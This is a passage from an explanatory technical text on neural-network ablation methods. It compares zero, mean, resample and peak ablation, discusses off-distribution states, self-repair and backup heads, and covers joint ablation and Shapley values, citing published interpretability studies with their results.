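Morcos and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation before settling on zero. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, clamping feature maps to their means did significantly more damage than clamping them to zero, the reverse of the worked example. A likely reason is that these networks use ReLU, so a feature map that detects nothing outputs zeros, which makes zero an ordinary value. The mean combines many zeros with a few large activations, so clamping to it adds a weak signal for the feature to every image.

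Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value, which they call peak ablation. They tested it on random sets of neurons inside the attention heads of four transformers. In Mistral 7B, ablating half of these neurons lowered next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling lowered it to between 18% and 27%, depending on whether the activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. In an image transformer, however, peak, mean and zero ablation did about equally well. In the language model RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation.

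Zero and mean ablation should agree when a unit's mean activation is close to zero. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared the two methods in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these units and measured how often the model still gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in new pairs. In five models, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations were very close to zero in the five models but often significantly different from zero in GPT-2.

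The control with random units gives a less reassuring picture:

| Method | Drop after ablating selected units | Drop after ablating random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| Mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

The damage from the selected units barely changed, but their advantage over random units shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1. Most of the extra damage from random units probably came from GPT-2 and Gemma, since replacing an activation with a value very close to zero is nearly the same as zero ablation. As Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the procedure, they averaged over all units in all layers, so every ablated unit received the same value instead of its own mean. Using each unit's own mean could give results that agree less with zero ablation, because the average over all units can be near zero even when many individual means are not.

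Zero ablation can also miss a large effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations on one language differ from those on six others. Setting the 188 English-specific neurons to zero raised the loss on English text by only 0.011, while setting them to their average over the other six languages raised it by 1.466. On English text, the average activation of these neurons is about half a standard deviation from zero but about 1.6 standard deviations from their average on the other languages, so zero ablation changes their activations much less.

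The position of zero cannot explain every such difference. The Spanish-specific neurons had an average activation close to zero on the other languages, yet replacing their activations with that average raised the loss by 1.843, while zero ablation raised it by only 0.165.

Spoofing may also cause some of the damage, because a value typical of other languages signals to later layers that the text is not English. Shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. This rules out the size of the shift as the cause, but deletion and spoofing remain possible. An experiment that changed the language of the model's output provides evidence for spoofing. Replacing the values of the English neurons that had negative averages, and making a matching change to another language's neurons, switched the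 output from English to the intended language about 75% of the time.

### The off-distribution objection

A more general objection is that ablation puts a network into off-distribution states, which no ordinary input produces, so the results may show how the network breaks down rather than how it normally works. Resampling, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, does not solve this. Suppose two units both have an activation of 5 on class A and 3 on class B. Resampling one of them can produce a 5 alongside a 3, a combination that never occurs naturally even though each value is normal on its own.

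Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between a network's natural states will eventually produce an unnatural state, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius *r*, taking the horizontal coordinate from the state at the far right and the vertical coordinate from the state at the very top gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods of altering activations.

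Grant and colleagues argue that states that natural inputs never produce are often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state *h* by a weight matrix *W*, adding a change *v* has no effect when *Wv* = 0, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Other changes are harmful because they activate pathways that natural inputs do not. They built a small network in which an intervention changed the output from class B to class A, as intended. For one of the two kinds of class B input, the change depended entirely on a hidden unit that was inactive on all natural inputs. The experiment would have seemed to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. In an extended version, the same intervention gave the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

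Whether a divergence from the network's natural states is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A result obtained in an unnatural state may be acceptable evidence that changing certain activations can control the output, but poor evidence about how the network normally produces it. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states and repeating the test in different contexts. They had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

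Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states can identify interventions that succeed only through a normally silent pathway. They planted extra pathways, silent on all the test prompts, in four language models of up to seven billion parameters. They then switched these pathways off to find which interventions had depended on them. Two measures of distance failed to identify these interventions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns and never above 0.62 on any task. Successes that depended on a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than those that didn't.

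Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They limited each later unit to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A refined version did better on some models, but not reliably.

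In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring for experiments that copy activations from one prompt to another, but the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations was unnatural. Resample ablation can produce such combinations. Liu and Chen also studied interventions meant to change one answer into another, so their low figure does not show that zero ablation is reliable.

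Another reply to the objection is that no single replacement value is correct, because the choice of value partly defines the question being tested. To solve the IOI task, a model must work out both that the next word is a name and which name it is. Zero ablation can remove both kinds of information. Mean ablation over IOI prompts keeps the first, since all the prompts call for a name, while mean ablation over general text largely removes it. A component that only signals that a name comes next may therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation over IOI prompts, and both results can be right.

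The same applies to the choice between mean and resample ablation. Suppose a model must identify which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation, it can only guess, so its accuracy should be about one in three. With resample ablation, activations taken from an athlete in a different sport point to a particular wrong answer, so accuracy can fall to zero.

This reply explains why careful studies can get different results, but it does not fully answer the objection. Researchers can choose which information to remove, but they rarely want to measure spoofing, the effect of the replacement value sending a misleading signal to later layers. Unless they can show that spoofing is small, they can't tell how much of a large ablation effect comes from the missing information.

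### Choosing a method and reporting it

The first decision is which information to remove. To study one feature, such as the landmark in a sentence, counterfactual ablation with carefully matched inputs is usually the best choice. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it to zero and mean ablation, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its natural states. To measure everything a unit contributes, mean ablation over a broad reference set is a reasonable default, and optimal ablation is better if there is enough compute for it. Zero ablation is useful as a quick first test, or when zero is a common value for the unit.

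A histogram of the unit's activations shows whether the replacement is a typical value, and would have shown why zero ablation barely affected the English neurons in Llama. It does not show whether the replacement is unnatural in combination with the activations of other units. Control units should receive the same kind of replacement as the selected units, because the results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues show that changing the replacement can affect the control result more than the main result. A report should also state which inputs were used to obtain the mean or the resampled values.

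Accuracy alone is a poor measure because it changes only when an answer crosses a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers alongside other measures. Loss is a useful addition because it shows confident errors that can cancel out in an average logit difference.

Reporting results from two methods takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on the replacement value. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of circuits, the sets of components a model relies on for a task. They used zero ablation on six tasks in five models, then repeated the experiments using the mean over altered prompts as the replacement. In their main setting, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86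 for circuits of individual neurons. A main finding was that ablating another task's heads and blocks hurts a task about as much as ablating its own. With one of their two ways of selecting components, the difference was 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation, so the finding did not depend on which of the two replacement values they used.

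## When other parts of the network compensate

A network can rely on a component even if ablating it has no effect, whatever value replaces its activation. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time when at least one of two units works, and 50% of the time when neither does. Removing either unit alone does not change accuracy, so ablating one unit at a time would make both look useless. Removing both lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

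### Redundant units

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They removed units one at a time and in pairs from its 20-unit first hidden layer. Removing a pair did more damage than the two single ablations added together. For one pair, removing both units made the network misread more than half of the 6s it had read correctly with only one of them removed.

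An extra loss of accuracy from a joint ablation doesn't prove that two units do the same job. Suppose the right digit leads by 3 logits, and two units that detect different features each add 2 logits to that lead. Removing either unit leaves the right digit ahead by 1, but removing both puts it behind by 1 and makes the answer wrong. Measured in logits, the joint loss is just the sum of the two single losses. A joint ablation can also improve accuracy by more than the single ablations combined. Removing another pair of units raised accuracy on 5s by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 for the single ablations.

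Meyes and colleagues also measured recovery through retraining, which is easily confused with redundancy. They removed 25% of the feature maps in one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and then resumed training. After one pass through the training data, top-five accuracy (how often the right label was among the network's top five guesses) was within one point of its original level. After several rounds of removal and retraining, about 80% of the layer's feature maps were gone and accuracy was still less than four points below the original. Because retraining changes the weights, these results show what the remaining units can learn to do, but not that they were already doing it before the removal.

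### Direct and total effects

Later components may also offset a loss while all the weights stay fixed, which researchers call self-repair. To detect it, they compare two effects of the same ablation:

- The **total effect** is the whole change in the output when later components respond to the ablation. An ordinary ablation measures this.
- The **direct effect** is the change in the output when every other component keeps the activation it had in the intact network.

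In a transformer, researchers can calculate a component's direct contribution without ablating anything. To compute the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a normalisation factor, which grows with the stream's overall size, and multiplies the result by a set of output weights for each token. If the factor is held fixed, the contributions of all the components add up:

direct contribution to a token's logit = (component's output · token's output weights) / normalisation factor

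Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct contribution

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a helpful head means that removing it also made later components perform worse.

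### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered the best-known case of self-repair by accident while tracing how GPT-2 small solves the IOI task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found three "name mover" heads in the late layers that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To check whether they had missed any, they ablated all three at once, using mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names. The difference between the logits of the two names fell by only 5%.

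Other heads had made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and named them "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names or mainly the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout produced the backups, since training with it favors models that have spares.

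Self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated the model's layers one at a time, using resample ablation with 15 other prompts. They compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation.

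When an attention layer was ablated, later layers compensated in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top answer, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was ablated. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less when the ablated attention layer had favoured that answer.

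In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers accounted for much of the compensation after ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the feed-forward layers. At that layer, the size of the direct effect removed explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

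Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families, using resample ablation. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, giving the right answer a higher logit without the head than with it.

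Part of the repair came from the normalisation factor. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. If *S* is the factor before the ablation and *S′* the factor after it, and no other component responds, then:

change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct contribution

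Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect, even though no later component behaves differently.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers, normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. The replacement value also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, they examined the tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The normalisation factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

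Another part came from neurons that had been opposing the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the other 0.7 counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of it. In Llama-7B, whose feed-forward layers have 11,008 neurons each, they tested one head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's effect.

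However, different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple rules.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) argued that self-repair does follow a simple rule. In their account, many later components already oppose an earlier component's signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and an ablation releases this opposition. The later components do not switch on to replace what is missing.

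Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model had to judge statements true or false, given in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

They did not simply delete the core's signal but varied its strength on a scale they call the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the core's activation as it was, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, so that it carries no information about which is true, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Any replacement value *v* has a place on this scale:

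dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a′* − *a*)

Here *a* is the activation on the current input, *a′* is the activation on its partner, and *m* is the midpoint between them.

In the earlier example with classes A and B, the unit's activation is 5 on A and 3 on B, so *m* is 4. For a class A input, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(4 − 0) / (3 − 5) = −4. This reverses the class signal at four times its natural strength, which is why the margin went from +2 to −8. For a class B input, the dose is +4, which strengthens the right answer. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for both classes, and resample ablation gives a dose of +1 or −1.

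At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core's signal altered to match, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A unit with a negative slope is a "counterweight", which contributes more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a "relay", which passes the signal on. The strongest counterweight in the Qwen model has a baseline of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. In the intact model, where the dose is +1, the line gives a contribution of −2.95, so the neuron works against the right verdict. At a dose of 0, its contribution rises to −1.79. An ablation study would record this rise of 1.16 as self-repair,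 although the neuron's response to the core has not changed.

Of the 81 later units tested across the four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. These proportions may not hold for the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

The evidence is stronger for a steady response than for an exactly straight line. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two doses in between, depending on the model. That counts against the idea that most of these units stay unchanged until the signal is lost and then switch on. But joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the intermediate doses better than the fitted lines did, so the true responses are slightly curved. They level off beyond −1, so we can infer little from the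 law about an ablation with a dose of −4.

Ahmad and colleagues checked how much of the response normalisation explained in three units, one in each of three models, and found that it was at most 4.5%. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's activation for one from the opposite class. Swapping need not shrink the residual stream, whereas deletion tends to, and they say that their check does not carry over to deletions.

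The main results come from one true/false task, with the answer read at a single token. As a check, Ahmad and colleagues applied the method to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of these were backup name movers. The steepest slope, seven times the next steepest, was for a head that normally suppresses the name that the name movers copy. Of the other three heads, two were backup heads with no measurable response, and one had a clearly curved response.

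These results are good evidence that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model, and they fit the opposing layers and neurons that the two earlier studies found. But self-repair can have other causes. Normalisation is one when components are deleted, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may become active only after an ablation.

### Joint ablation

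Researchers can account for redundancy by ablating components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty units form 190 pairs, and the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776. Cumulative ablation needs far fewer tests, but its results depend on the order of removal.

Wang and colleagues used joint ablation to test whether their circuit of 26 heads was complete. They removed the same heads from the isolated circuit and from the full model, then compared their performance. If the full model did much better, it had to contain backup components that the circuit left out. The 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, so they could only test a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no serious gap. But a search that added heads to the removed set one at a time to maximize the gap found subsets for which it reached 87% of the original logit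 difference. Finding no gap in a few random joint ablations is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

### Measuring direct effects

Direct effects show what a component adds to the output before any later component compensates. Researchers can calculate them for all components from a single run of the model, but direct effects leave out everything a component does through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so ranking layers by direct effect alone would make the early ones look unimportant.

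Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is a compromise that replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the network, such as from one head to another, and leaves the others intact. The researcher has to choose the routes and run the model again for each one. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching as one way to keep the model closer to its normal states. They also suggest either holding the normalisation factor fixed, which removes that source of self-repair, or avoiding zero ablation.

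Ablation studies that only need to sort components into important and unimportant ones can probably still do so fairly well. Self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for an ablated component, is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the main ones should still stand out. Borderline components may end up in the wrong group.

### Shapley values

Another approach divides the total damage among the components. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is a player's average contribution to a team's result. For a unit in a network:

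Shapley value = average, over all orders of removal, of (performance just before removing the unit − performance just after)

In the two-unit example, removing either unit first does no damage, and then removing the other does 40 points of damage. Each unit is removed first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 points. The values always add up to the damage from removing all the units, here 40 points.

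*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) applied this idea to lesion studies in a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which also measures interactions between elements. The paper tested the method on a model of a biological nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of real brains. Biologists face the same problem because, as Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues note, the vast majority of their knockout and perturbation studies disturb one element at a time.

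Exact Shapley values are out of reach for all but the smallest networks, since even 20 units have about 2.4 billion billion orders of removal. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated them for all 17,216 feature maps of Inception-v3, an image classifier, with three shortcuts:

1. They sampled random orders instead of using all of them.
2. They stopped following an order once the network's performance had collapsed, because further removals could change little.
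3. They concentrated the remaining samples on feature maps that might or might not belong in the top 100.

In tests, the second and third shortcuts each cut the work by roughly a factor of ten. Mean ablation of the ten feature maps with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random ones had no effect.

A Shapley value does not show whether a unit is redundant. Three quite different networks can give the same values:

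| How the two units work | Accuracy with both | With one | With neither | Drop from removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| Each adds separately | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Both are needed | 90% | 50% | 50% | 40 | 20 |

Researchers can distinguish these networks by their single and joint ablation effects, so they should report those effects alongside the Shapley values. Shapley values also average over many networks that have already lost a large share of their units, and the performance of those networks may be weak evidence of what a unit does in the intact one.
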